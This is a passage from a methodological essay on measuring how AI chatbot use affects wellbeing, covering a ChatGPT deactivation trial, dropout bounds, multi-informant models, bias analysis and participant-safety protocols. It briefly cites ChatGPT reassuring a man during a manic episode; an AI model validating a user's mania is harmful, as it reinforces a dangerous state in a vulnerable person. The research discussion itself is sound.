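| Competence | Not significant at the end | 0.18 |
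| Autonomy | Not significant at the end | 0.18 |

The p-value of 0.028 for loneliness during the break implies a 95% interval from about −0.19 to −0.01, so the effect could be twice as large as the estimate or close to zero. The researchers designed the trial to detect an effect of 0.3. When a study finds a significant effect much smaller than it was designed to detect, the true effect is often smaller than the estimate.

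The daily reports make the social effect more believable. People in the two-week group reported meeting more people each day than the others did, and the gap widened as the break went on. Gradual changes in habit would produce that pattern. People who only wanted to please the researchers could have reported meeting more people from the first day.

When people stopped using ChatGPT, loneliness fell more among those who had held an account for longer, but not among those who had used it more each day. If AI makes people lonely by taking up their time, loneliness should have fallen most among the heaviest daily users. But participants reported their own daily use, and people estimate their digital media use so inaccurately that the errors could hide such a pattern.

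The trial applies most directly to people who are willing to stop using AI. Someone who would refuse $40 a week because they depend on a chatbot for comfort could not take part, and might react very differently. The loneliness result also does not show that starting to use AI makes people lonelier by 0.10, because a break may prompt people to call friends they had neglected for reasons unrelated to AI.

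### Changes that appeared after the break

The gap between what people reported two weeks after the break (−0.43 for time on AI) and what their ChatGPT logs showed (−0.11) is weaker evidence of misreporting than it may seem. Only 326 people shared logs, compared with 442 who answered the survey, and logged time varied a great deal. The logged estimate's p-value of 0.80 implies an interval from about −1.0 to +0.8, so the logs are compatible with a drop as large as the reported one, and also with a large increase. The two figures also aren't strictly comparable, because Zhao and colleagues analysed the logs on a logarithmic scale.

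The results for competence and autonomy are harder to interpret, because the groups did not differ significantly on either at the end of the break. One explanation is that the benefit was delayed. Suppose doing without AI taught people to rely on themselves, which raised their sense of competence by 0.18, while the inconvenience lowered it by 0.18. The two effects would cancel out during the break, and the benefit would appear only when people could use AI again.

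A change in how people judge themselves would produce the same scores. After two weeks without AI, ordinary work with it may feel easy, and people may rate themselves as more competent even though their skills haven't changed. Or they may have underrated themselves while they used AI every day, in which case the break made their answers more accurate.

Chance or dropout could also explain the autonomy result. It was only just significant after adjustment for multiple tests, and 76% of the two-week group answered the follow-up survey, compared with 66% of the one-day group. A questionnaire can't show which explanation is right. The tests of skill without AI described earlier could help if participants took them before the break, at its end and two weeks later.

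### When people know which group they are in

Participants know whether they have given up ChatGPT for two weeks. Those who expect a break to do them good may feel better because they expect to, or they may report feeling better because they think the researchers want them to, which psychologists call a demand effect. Neither has to be large to matter here. If one in five people in the two-week group under-reported their loneliness by half a standard deviation, the group's average would fall by 0.10 standard deviations, which is the whole effect.

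Zhao and colleagues had the comparison group stop using AI for one day, partly to reduce demand effects. Both groups agreed to the same thing and both gave up AI, so neither was obviously the untreated group. But people who stopped for a day must have suspected that they were the comparison group, and they had also missed the chance of an $80 bonus. If some were disappointed and reported lower wellbeing as a result, the two-week group would look better by comparison.

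The lack of a clear effect on mood is some evidence against a general wish to please, since people with that wish would probably have reported better moods too. It is weaker evidence against a specific expectation, because someone who has read that AI isolates people may expect a break to make them less lonely without expecting it to make them happier.

Researchers can ask everyone before assignment what they think a break would do for their sleep, mood and friendships. If only the people who expected to feel less lonely did so, their expectations, rather than the break, could well explain the change, though some of them may just have known themselves well. Describing the study neutrally also helps, as does including measures that expectations can't easily affect, such as recorded sleep. Expectations are easier to control in trials that compare versions of a chatbot, because participants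 needn't know that other versions exist.

### Measuring after a break

If heavy use does impair people's judgement, the worst time to ask about its effects may be while they are still using the chatbot. A break might allow their judgement to recover, but researchers would need to ask about the right period. Take a user whose functioning falls from 6 to 5 out of 10 during heavy use, while she comes to overrate it by a point:

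| | Actual functioning | Error in judgement | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before heavy use | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| During heavy use | 5 | +1 | 6 |
| After a break | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Her three ratings are honest but show no harm, because the harm had ended by the time she could judge it accurately. After the break, researchers should therefore also ask her to rate the earlier month, which she may now give a 5. Like the then-test, this rating depends on her memory, and she may exaggerate the contrast if she is proud of having stopped. Her answer would be more convincing if she also remembered missing three days of work and her employer's records showed the same absences.

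Asking about the present works better when the harm outlasts the error in judgement. If she has lost her job, her rating may drop after the break only because her judgement has recovered, as in the earlier example of the man whose delusion had gone.

Nobody knows how long ordinary users' judgement would take to recover, or whether it needs to, so relying on one survey at the end of a break is risky. Repeated surveys, like those Zhao and colleagues used, can distinguish a few irritable early days from a lasting change. The comparison group should answer on the same dates, and both groups should rate the same earlier month.

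### When more people drop out of one group

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start of a trial, but they may stop being comparable as people drop out. Dropout, like missed daily prompts, biases results most when it depends on how people feel. In Anthropic's survey of Claude users, fewer than a third of the original respondents answered again six months later.

The *WWC Standards Brief for Attrition*, from the What Works Clearinghouse, which sets standards for education research in the United States, covers both total dropout and the difference in dropout rates between groups. The US Office of Population Affairs (OPA, 2023) gives approximate limits for such a standard. With 10% dropout overall, the groups' dropout rates may differ by up to about 6 percentage points, and with 30%, by up to about 4.

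In the deactivation trial, 20% of participants had dropped out by the end of the break. The researchers kept 263 of 306 people in the two-week group (85.9%) and 237 of 319 in the one-day group (74.3%). The gap of 11.7 percentage points is about twice what the standard would allow. A likely reason is that people expecting an $80 bonus had more cause to stay.

Zhao and colleagues used two statistical methods to adjust for dropout and got similar results. Such methods generally assume that people who leave resemble people with the same recorded characteristics and earlier answers who stay. If the loneliest people in the one-day group left because they had become lonelier during the trial, and nothing in their records predicted that change, the adjustment would not correct for their absence.

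Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed a way to calculate how much dropout could matter without this assumption. It treats the group that kept more people as containing some extra members, who would have left if they had been in the other group. The share of extra members is the gap in retention divided by the higher retention rate:

(0.8595 − 0.7429) / 0.8595 = 13.6%

This is about 36 of the 263 people. Nobody knows which 36 they are, so the method considers the two extremes:

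1. Remove the 36 least lonely people from the two-week group, and compare the remaining 227 with all 237 in the one-day group. This is the least favourable result for the break.
2. Put them back, remove the 36 loneliest instead and compare again. This is the most favourable result.

An exact answer requires the trial's data, but a rough estimate is possible. If scores follow a bell curve, removing 13.6% from one end moves the average by 0.25 standard deviations. Researchers can reduce this shift by adjusting for loneliness before the trial. If scores before and after correlate at 0.8, which is an assumed but reasonable figure, the shift shrinks to about 0.15. The effect of −0.10 could then be anywhere from −0.25 to +0.05, before allowing for random error. The whole range would be below zero only if the correlation exceeded about 0.92.

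So dropout alone could explain the fall in loneliness, but only if the extra people were all at one extreme, which is unlikely. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on how people work with AI, shows how wide these ranges can get. It trimmed 29.3% of the control group, and an effect of +0.77 points on one task became a range from −1.58 to +1.90.

Lee's method assumes monotonicity, which means that assignment can't make some people more likely to stay in the study and others less likely. In the deactivation trial, this requires that everyone who would have finished in the one-day group would also have finished in the two-week group. That is doubtful. The bonus probably kept some people in, but a programmer who could easily manage one day without AI might quit after a week of missed deadlines.

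Lee notes that this assumption can't be tested from the outcomes and dropout alone. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) relaxes it by letting the direction differ between kinds of people, so a bonus could keep students in the study while a long break makes programmers drop out. Using people's characteristics this way can also narrow the range. Without any such assumption, researchers have to trim both groups, and the same rough calculation gives a range from −0.60 to +0.40, which is too wide to be useful.

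Even a narrow range would apply only to people who would have finished the trial in either group. It would not cover people who would have dropped out whichever group they were in, and those people may include the users who find a break hardest.

Preventing dropout is much better than correcting for it. In a deactivation trial, researchers could pay both groups the same substantial amount for completing the surveys, and pay separately for staying off AI. A larger payment at the end also helps keep people in the study. Chandra and colleagues decided against one because they thought it fairer to pay participants for each part they completed, and about 25% of them dropped out. Researchers running a year-long study should recruit people they can still contact if those people leave a survey website.

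Participants who break the rules should stay in the study and in their randomly assigned group. If researchers drop everyone who used ChatGPT during the break, the group assigned to take a break loses the people who found it hardest to stop, while the other group keeps similar people. Participants who want to quit the surveys could still answer one last question about how they are, or agree to keep wearing the wristband.

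## Combining measures that disagree

Even in a trial with almost no dropouts, participants may report being fine while their partners disagree and their wristbands record less sleep. To interpret such results, researchers need to know which of the four failures of self-report each method can detect.

| Method | Poor insight | Changed standards | Concealment | Faulty recall | Cost | Main weakness |
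|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience sampling | Little help | Little help without vignettes | Little help | Strong help | Mostly participants' time | People may skip prompts when they feel bad |
| Informants | Help with visible behaviour | Help, unless their own standards shift | Some help | Some help | Recruiting and questioning a second person | They see part of a life and may dislike AI |
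| Behavioural markers | Strong help for use and tested skills | Strong help for use and tested skills | Logs help, but text holds only what people chose to write | Strong help for use | Low for logs, higher for supervised tests | Many show use rather than wellbeing |
| Passive sensing | Strong help for sleep and movement | Strong help for sleep and movement | Strong help while the device is on | Strong help | Devices, software and checks on missing data | It can't record satisfaction or loneliness |

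### Why measures should fail for different reasons

A man's questionnaire, his answers to phone prompts and his wife's report may all indicate that a chatbot has made him calmer, but all three rely on his own account if his wife is only repeating what he told her.

In epidemiology, triangulation means answering one question with several methods that have different biases. Treur, Lukas and colleagues (2024), in *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions*, advise researchers to choose the methods before the study starts. According to *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, the biases should ideally run in opposite directions.

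Treur and colleagues cite research by Brion and colleagues on breastfeeding and children's cognitive development. Better-off mothers breastfeed more in the United Kingdom but less in Brazil, so a benefit that appears in both countries is hard to attribute to wealth. A chatbot study could use relatives' opinions of AI in the same way. If relatives who like AI and relatives who dislike it both report that users have become withdrawn, prejudice is unlikely to explain the reports.

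Researchers often average their measures, which reduces random error but doesn't remove bias. Suppose a chatbot's true effect on wellbeing is −0.20 standard deviations. One outside measure shows this correctly, but three questionnaires each show −0.05 because users' standards have shifted. The average is (3 × −0.05 − 0.20) / 4 = −0.09, and a fourth questionnaire with the same bias would move it further from the true effect.

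Averaging can also throw away useful information. *Integrating multi-informant reports of youth mental health* describes research on children whose parents reported disruptive behaviour but whose teachers did not. These children tended to misbehave with their parents but not with other adults. Both reports were right, but an average would have suggested mild disruption everywhere.

### Models for several measures

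The multitrait-multimethod approach measures several things in several ways. A chatbot study might cover loneliness, sleep and work, and ask both the user and a partner about each. *Examining Quadratic Relationships Between Traits and Methods in Two Multitrait-Multimethod Models* explains that different measures of the same thing should agree closely, and measures of different things should be distinct. If users' answers about sleep correlated 0.60 with their answers about loneliness but only 0.25 with their recorded sleep, the sleep question would mostly be measuring how people tend to answer questions.

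The usual statistical version splits each score into three parts:

score = trait + method + noise

*Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement* sets out the key assumption that traits, methods and noise are uncorrelated. That is doubtful here, because the loneliest users may also be the ones whose judgement declines most, in which case the error in self-report would depend on loneliness.

The model also works from correlations, which stay the same if every user's score rises by 0.15. To find a shift like that, researchers also have to compare averages. Geiser, Burns and Servera (2014), in *Testing for measurement invariance and latent mean differences across methods*, provide a way to test whether different raters' scores are on the same scale before comparing their averages.

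Another kind of model gives each informant a separate factor, an underlying quantity inferred from several answers. Researchers choose one person's reports as the reference, and the other informants' factors capture the part of their reports that the reference doesn't predict. *Analyzing Statistical Mediation with Multiple Informants* describes this approach for children, mothers and fathers, with several questions on each topic.

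The key assumption is that the reference is a suitable standard for comparison. *Convergent and Discriminant Validities of SCBE-30 Questionnaire* notes that the meaning of the results depends on which reference researchers choose. If they choose the user's reports, the model assigns anything that only the partner notices to the partner's factor, so hidden harm looks like a quirk of the partner. If they choose the partner's reports, the user's private sadness looks like a quirk of the user. It makes sense to run the model with each reference and report both sets of results.

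Researchers can also use latent class analysis, which treats the truth as unknown and estimates it from the pattern of agreement among the measures. It sorts people into cases and non-cases. Its best-known version, the Hui-Walter method, uses two tests in two groups. Each group yields three independent proportions, making six in total to estimate six unknowns: the share of true cases in each group and the sensitivity and specificity of each test.

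The calculation works only if each test is equally accurate in both groups, the groups differ in how common the condition is, and the tests err independently of each other. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of sheep and goats, lists these assumptions. If chatbot users have lost insight, the questionnaire is less sensitive for them than for non-users. This difference adds a seventh unknown, so the method fails in the case that worries researchers.

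The assumption that measures err independently can fail just as easily. Suppose that a user's questionnaire and a partner's report each miss 30 of 100 cases. If they err independently, both will miss about 9. If the partner repeats what the user says, both will miss all 30, and the model will treat most of those people as healthy. Ignoring such dependence biases the estimates of both accuracy and prevalence, according to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*. The sheep and goat study used four tests and allowed for dependence between those that measured the same biological process. A chatbot study could allow for dependence between the user's and partner's reports if it also had sleep and work records.

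### Rescaling the outside measures

The small harm from the first section illustrates what outside measures can add. Its true effect is −0.20, but self-report shows −0.05. Two outside measures are also available. Informant reports show 0.6 of any change in wellbeing, and time spent with other people shows 0.4 of it.

| Measure | Share of a change it registers | Effect in the trial | Rescaled effect |
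|---|---|---|---|
| Informants | 0.6 | −0.12 | −0.12 / 0.6 = −0.20 |
| In-person time | 0.4 | −0.08 | −0.08 / 0.4 = −0.20 |
| Self-report | 1 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The two outside measures agree on −0.20, so the shift in self-report is −0.05 − (−0.20) = +0.15.

Combining all three rescaled figures at this point would be a mistake. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (Fu and Green, 2025) recommends giving more precise measures more weight. If the three are equally noisy before rescaling, self-report gets about two-thirds of the weight and the combined estimate is −0.10, half the true harm. The method assumes that the treatment doesn't change the errors in any measure, and a response shift violates that assumption.

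Rescaling also widens the margin of error. With 5,000 people in each group, the 95% margin is ±0.04 for self-report, ±0.07 for the rescaled informants and ±0.10 for rescaled in-person time. With 300 in each group, the margins are ±0.16, ±0.27 and ±0.40, which are too wide to detect a shift of 0.15.

Researchers have to estimate the scaling factors from data gathered before anyone used the chatbot. They can't just compare informants' ratings with self-report, because random error in self-report would make the factor too low. Fu and Green instead use a third variable that predicts wellbeing but not the errors in either measure. Suppose that before the trial, people with chronic pain score 0.50 lower than others on self-report and 0.30 lower on informants' ratings. The factor for informants is then 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. Unemployment would be a poor choice for scaling in-person time, because losing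 a job reduces time with colleagues no matter how the person feels.

Their method also allows the treatment itself to be the third variable, but that would make the comparison useless here. The factor for informants would be −0.12 / −0.05 = 2.4, and the rescaled effect would be −0.12 / 2.4 = −0.05. This matches the self-report effect only because the factor was calculated from that effect.

Factors from before the trial may also be unreliable for measuring change, because people in pain differ from other people in lasting ways, and an informant may see a lasting difference more easily than a recent change. Researchers can run two surveys before exposure, a few months apart, to check whether informants also register 0.6 of the changes.

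Researchers have no data on existing users from before exposure, so they have to borrow a factor from non-users or another study. *Transportability of Outcome Measurement Error Correction* (2019) points out that outside data usually cover only people under ordinary conditions, which here would mean people without the chatbot. Such data can't show whether informants judge users and non-users by the same standard.

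### How the rescaling fails

The calculation assumed that the outside measures were unbiased. If they aren't, what researchers get is:

rescaled effect = true effect + bias / scaling factor

Suppose some informants dislike AI, and this lowers the average informant rating of users by 0.06. The effect estimated from informant ratings is then −0.18 instead of −0.12, and the rescaled effect is −0.18 / 0.6 = −0.30.

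In-person time can be even more misleading. Suppose chatbots cut it by a further 0.10 without making anyone worse off. This could easily happen if people stop asking one another for help with work, since losing those conversations may not make anyone less happy. In-person time would then show −0.18, and the rescaled effect would be −0.18 / 0.4 = −0.45, more than twice the true harm. The weaker a marker's link to wellbeing, the more rescaling magnifies any bias in the marker.

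*Living with AI Companions* linked heavier chatbot use to less human contact and lower wellbeing, but that doesn't mean every lost hour of contact does harm. If both failures happened in the same trial, the informant and in-person-time measures would both be −0.18 before rescaling, and a reader could easily mistake the match for confirmation.

Even the original results have another explanation. Suppose the true effect is −0.05 and self-report is right. If informants are biased by −0.09 and chatbots harmlessly replace 0.06 of in-person time, informants will show −0.12 and in-person time −0.08, as before. If these two biases are unrelated, a single shift in self-report is the simpler explanation, because both biases would need to be just the right size. But they may be related. A sister who sees less of her brother may blame the chatbot and therefore rate him lower. Recorded sleep would be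 a useful fourth measure because her opinion can't affect it.

Fu and Green advise researchers to test whether the effects on different measures are in the ratio that the scaling factors predict, which here is 1 to 0.6 to 0.4. If the effects don't fit that ratio, researchers can instead report each one separately. Researchers can also test whether the measures work the same way in every group. Fu and Green did this for an experiment on political canvassing with 1,578 people and got a p-value of 0.171, which they describe as not decisive. A non-significant result in a trial of that size is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot did not change people's standards.

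### Reporting a range

Since nobody knows the exact biases, researchers should show how their results change under different plausible ones. This is called quantitative bias analysis, and few researchers do it. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* (Gerlach-Wood, Tilling and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 565 medical studies, 44% of which mentioned measurement error. Only 7% of the studies that mentioned it investigated or corrected for it.

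The simplest useful version tries several values of each unknown. For the informants' result of −0.12, the true effect is (−0.12 − bias) / scaling factor:

| Bias in informants' ratings | Factor 0.5 | Factor 0.6 | Factor 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.06 (they dislike AI) | −0.12 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| 0 | −0.24 | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| +0.06 (they like it) | −0.36 | −0.30 | −0.26 |

Every cell shows more harm than the −0.05 from self-report. Each cell also needs a margin for random error, which would be around ±0.07 with 5,000 people in each group.

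A tipping-point analysis calculates how large a bias would overturn the conclusion. At a factor of 0.6, an informant bias of −0.09 would remove all evidence of a shift in self-report, and a bias of −0.12 would remove all evidence of harm. In the earlier example where half the informants disliked AI, the bias was −0.15, which is large enough to do both, so readers shouldn't accept this result until the researchers have measured informants' opinions of AI. *Robust Designs for Prospective Randomized Trials Surveying Sensitive Topics* (2021) describes a similar test by VanderWeele and Li for outcomes such as whether someone is depressed.

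The range has to be realistic, because small biases can distort results. *Effects of differential measurement error in self-reported diet* (Aaby and Siddique, 2021) simulated trials of a diet that cut salt intake by 22%. In one case, a slight change in how the treated group reported their food made the reduction look like 32%.

Researchers can ask outside experts for plausible values of a bias before anyone has seen the results. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* suggests asking what effect the bias would produce if the treatment did nothing. Each expert then marks a range that they think is twice as likely to contain the answer as not. Suppose the experts put the informants' bias between −0.06 and +0.02. This is roughly a bell curve with an average of −0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.04. If a computer draws thousands of values from this curve and applies each to the trial, the estimates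 will centre on −0.17, and 95% of them will lie between −0.30 and −0.04, not counting random error. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting −0.20 alone, because it includes the experts' uncertainty about the bias.

Dropout and informants' prejudice can occur in the same study, and *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* warns that analysing biases one at a time can mislead. Researchers should analyse both together, because a range that allows for only one will usually be too narrow.

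### Reading a disagreement

Ranges apply to groups. To understand why the measures disagree, researchers have to look at which ones moved.

| Pattern | Possible explanations | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Users report being well, informants report a decline | Poor insight, changed standards, concealment or prejudice | Factual answers from both, vignettes, recorded sleep |
| Users report a decline, informants see none | Private distress, higher expectations or recovered judgement | Momentary mood, the then-test, work and sleep records |
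| Only in-person time falls | Lost contact that mattered little, or early withdrawal | Which contacts stopped, and whether users miss them |
| Informants report a decline, records don't change | Prejudice, or something that devices can't record, such as irritability | Opinions of AI, a second informant from another setting |
| Everything agrees | A real change, or one shared source | Whether informants saw it or heard it from the user |

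Sometimes users are right about their own wellbeing when observers disagree. *Integrating multi-informant reports of youth mental health* gives the example of social anxiety in adolescents, who often disagree with their parents about it. The anxiety mostly appears among people their own age, where parents seldom see it, and parents' ratings often fail to predict how adolescents say they react to their peers. Researchers used to suspect the adolescents of playing down their symptoms, but the parents may simply lack information.

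Observers can also misinterpret what they correctly observe. A woman who has spent years going out four nights a week with friends who drink heavily might start using a chatbot and stay at home more. Her phone records more hours at home and fewer steps, and her sister tells the researchers that she has withdrawn, but she reports that her life has improved. She may well be right, because the two phone measures and her sister's account contradict her only on the assumption that going out was good for her.

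The researchers should ask her what she gave up and whether she wants it back. They should also look at parts of her life where it is less debatable which changes are harmful. If she now sleeps longer and no longer misses work, most of the conflict disappears. If she has also stopped seeing the one friend she says she loves, the researchers should give her sister's account more weight.

### Is it paternalistic to correct people's answers?

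A critic could object that nobody should overrule a person about her own life. If a woman reports that she is doing well and a researcher subtracts 0.15 from her score, the researcher seems to claim to know better than she does. This objection is strongest for satisfaction and mood, which only she can observe. It is much weaker for functioning, because it isn't insulting to trust a wristband's record of when she fell asleep over her own estimate.

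Correcting a group average doesn't imply that any particular user is mistaken. This only partly answers the objection, because a government could use the corrected average to restrict a product that she values.

Researchers would do better to publish both numbers and explain what each means. If users' standards have changed, −0.05 is the effect by their current standards and −0.20 is the effect by their earlier ones. Someone who has come to care less about parties hasn't made a mistake, so the earlier standard shouldn't automatically take priority. Researchers could show users both ratings after a break from the chatbot and ask which they now agree with.

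Ignoring the problem can also fail people. The man whom ChatGPT reassured during his mania saw things differently after he recovered. Taking him seriously means listening to what he said both at the time and afterwards.

### Two designs

A low-budget study can check for large harms and large shifts, but measuring a shift of 0.15 requires a larger study. The table assumes that participants have little experience with chatbots, and that researchers randomly assign them to use one or do something else, such as keep a journal.

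| | Small budget | Fuller study |
|---|---|---|
| People | 250 in each group | 1,900 in each group |
| Surveys | Two before the trial, one after three months | Two before the trial, then every three months for a year |
| Self-report | One wellbeing scale with several items, two vignettes, factual questions about the past week | The same, plus week-long bursts of phone prompts and a then-test for a random half |
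| Informants | One for each participant who can name one | Two, from different settings |
| Records | Usage logs for everyone, wristbands for a random 50 in each group | Usage logs and wristbands for everyone, a test of skill without AI |
| Final stage | None | A random half of the chatbot group stops for two weeks, then rates the month before |

If a fifth of participants drop out, the small study will have 200 people left in each group and the fuller study about 1,500. The small study would then have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 on self-report, assuming that scores before and after the trial correlate at 0.7. It would have less than a 20% chance of detecting a shift of 0.15 by comparing self-report with informants' reports, while the fuller study would have about an 84% chance. These figures assume that the scaling factor is known, the errors in the two measures are independent,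 and every participant has an informant, so both studies will do somewhat worse in practice.

When researchers can study only existing users, they can use the same measures in a deactivation experiment and apply the scaling factors from non-users. They should then widen the range of plausible biases.

The small study gives wristbands to only 100 people because a good reference measure in a random subsample can provide much of the information needed. In *Statistical issues related to dietary intake as the response variable*, Keogh, Carroll and colleagues (2016) simulated salt trials in which errors in self-report differed between the two groups. When a urine test and the questionnaire were equally reliable, testing 100 people and giving 900 others only the questionnaire was about as informative as testing 157 people, so the 900 questionnaires added only about as much information as 57 extra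 tests. Analysing the same data on the false assumption that the errors were equal in both groups produced biased estimates.

Researchers with money left over have to decide how to split it between more people and more measures. Fu and Green work through an example in which a study has 500 people, one measure and an extra $5,000. Each new measure costs $1,000 and each new person costs $10. The best choice is one more measure and 400 more people if the measures are reliable, or two more measures and 300 more people if they are unreliable. This calculation covers only precision, so it undervalues a measure that fails for a different reason from the others, which can also reveal a bias.

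### What to preregister

Researchers can make almost any disagreement fit their favourite theory once they have seen it. They should therefore publish a plan in advance. Treur and colleagues recommend that it state the causal question, the more specific question that each method answers, the main biases and their directions, and the results to expect both if the effect is real and if it isn't. A chatbot study should add:

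- the scaling factors, or the exact method for estimating them from data before the trial
- which measure serves as the reference for each part of wellbeing, such as the wristband for sleep and the user for mood
- the range of biases that the researchers will try, and who chose it
- how large a disagreement has to be before they stop combining measures and report them separately
- how they will handle participants who have no informant.

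The predictions should be specific. If chatbots do harm that users don't notice, self-report should barely change while informants' ratings, in-person time and sleep get worse. If chatbots merely replace dull conversations, only in-person time should fall. Treur and colleagues add that a weak measure may not reach statistical significance even when the effect is real, so researchers can specify in advance that only the direction of the effect counts for that measure.

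### When a participant seems to be in danger but reports being well

A single alarming sign can justify phoning a participant even when it is too little evidence for a published finding. Suppose a participant rates his mood 9 out of 10, while his wristband shows two hours of sleep a night for five nights and his brother writes that he is talking about a secret mission. Researchers can weigh these three measures against one another when they analyze the trial, but the high mood score is no reason to worry less about his safety, since mania could produce it.

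The closest guidance comes from suicide research. Nock, Kleiman and colleagues (2020), in *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies*, report the views of a panel of scientists, clinicians, lawyers and people who had been suicidal themselves. Of those who answered, 94% agreed that researchers should contact a high-risk participant directly. The same share wanted a response within 24 hours of a sign of imminent danger, and 72% wanted one within 12 hours. But the panel based the level of risk on what participants report, such as a wish to die, an intention, a plan and access to the means. A participant who reports being well would never set off that procedure. A chatbot study therefore needs its own rules:

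1. Before the trial, researchers tell participants who will look at the data, how often, and what will happen if something looks dangerous. They collect a phone number, an address and the name of at least one person they may contact. They also agree with each participant what to do if he doesn't answer.
2. A trained person checks that the signal is real, for example that the wristband wasn't in a drawer. Missing data can itself be a warning. *Digital Assessment of Metacognition Across the Psychosis Continuum* notes that people with psychosis may stop answering surveys or wearing sensors because their symptoms are getting worse.
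3. That person phones the participant, asks how he has been sleeping and what he has been doing, and asks directly about suicide. Questions about facts are better than "Are you all right?", to which he has already given his answer.
4. If he insists that he is well but the facts remain alarming, a clinician decides what to do next. This may include calling the contact he named. If he has become suspicious of that person, the clinician should choose someone else he agreed to.
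5. If his life seems to be in immediate danger, the clinician calls the emergency services. The panel split evenly on calling 911 for a welfare check in cases of high risk, partly because encounters with the police can themselves be dangerous, especially for people from ethnic minorities.

Response times depend on staffing. In *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, investigators contacted young participants within 15 minutes of a worrying answer, and contacted their parents if the participants did not reply within another 15. In *Anhedonia Links Sleep Problems and Suicidal Thoughts*, researchers checked adolescents' answers against preset thresholds twice a day. Nock and colleagues' panel accepted automated messages for low or moderate risk but preferred contact from a person when the risk was high.

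Most alarms from sensors are false, so frequent calls would often be unnecessary. They may also make reports less reliable. *Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research* warns that contacting people every time they report self-harm may discourage them from reporting it. In a chatbot trial, calls could also make reports less accurate in one group than in another. If heavy users stay up later and get more calls, they may learn to give reassuring answers, and the calls may also help them. Researchers should use the same thresholds in every group, record each call, and check whether the results change when they exclude answers given after a call.

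Some participants won't want to hear that their data look worrying. *From cognitive screening to digital phenotyping* argues that such research should respect a right not to know, and that people should get risk scores only with a clinician's involvement. Researchers can ask at the start whether participants want to learn about uncertain signs, such as a pattern that sometimes precedes depression. If a participant declines, researchers should still be able to make a call in an emergency, and the consent form has to make this clear.

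Such a call is a poor reason to remove a participant. The panel strongly opposed removing anyone for being at high risk, since these are the people such studies most need to understand. In a trial of a chatbot's safety, removing them would also delete the worst outcomes from the results.
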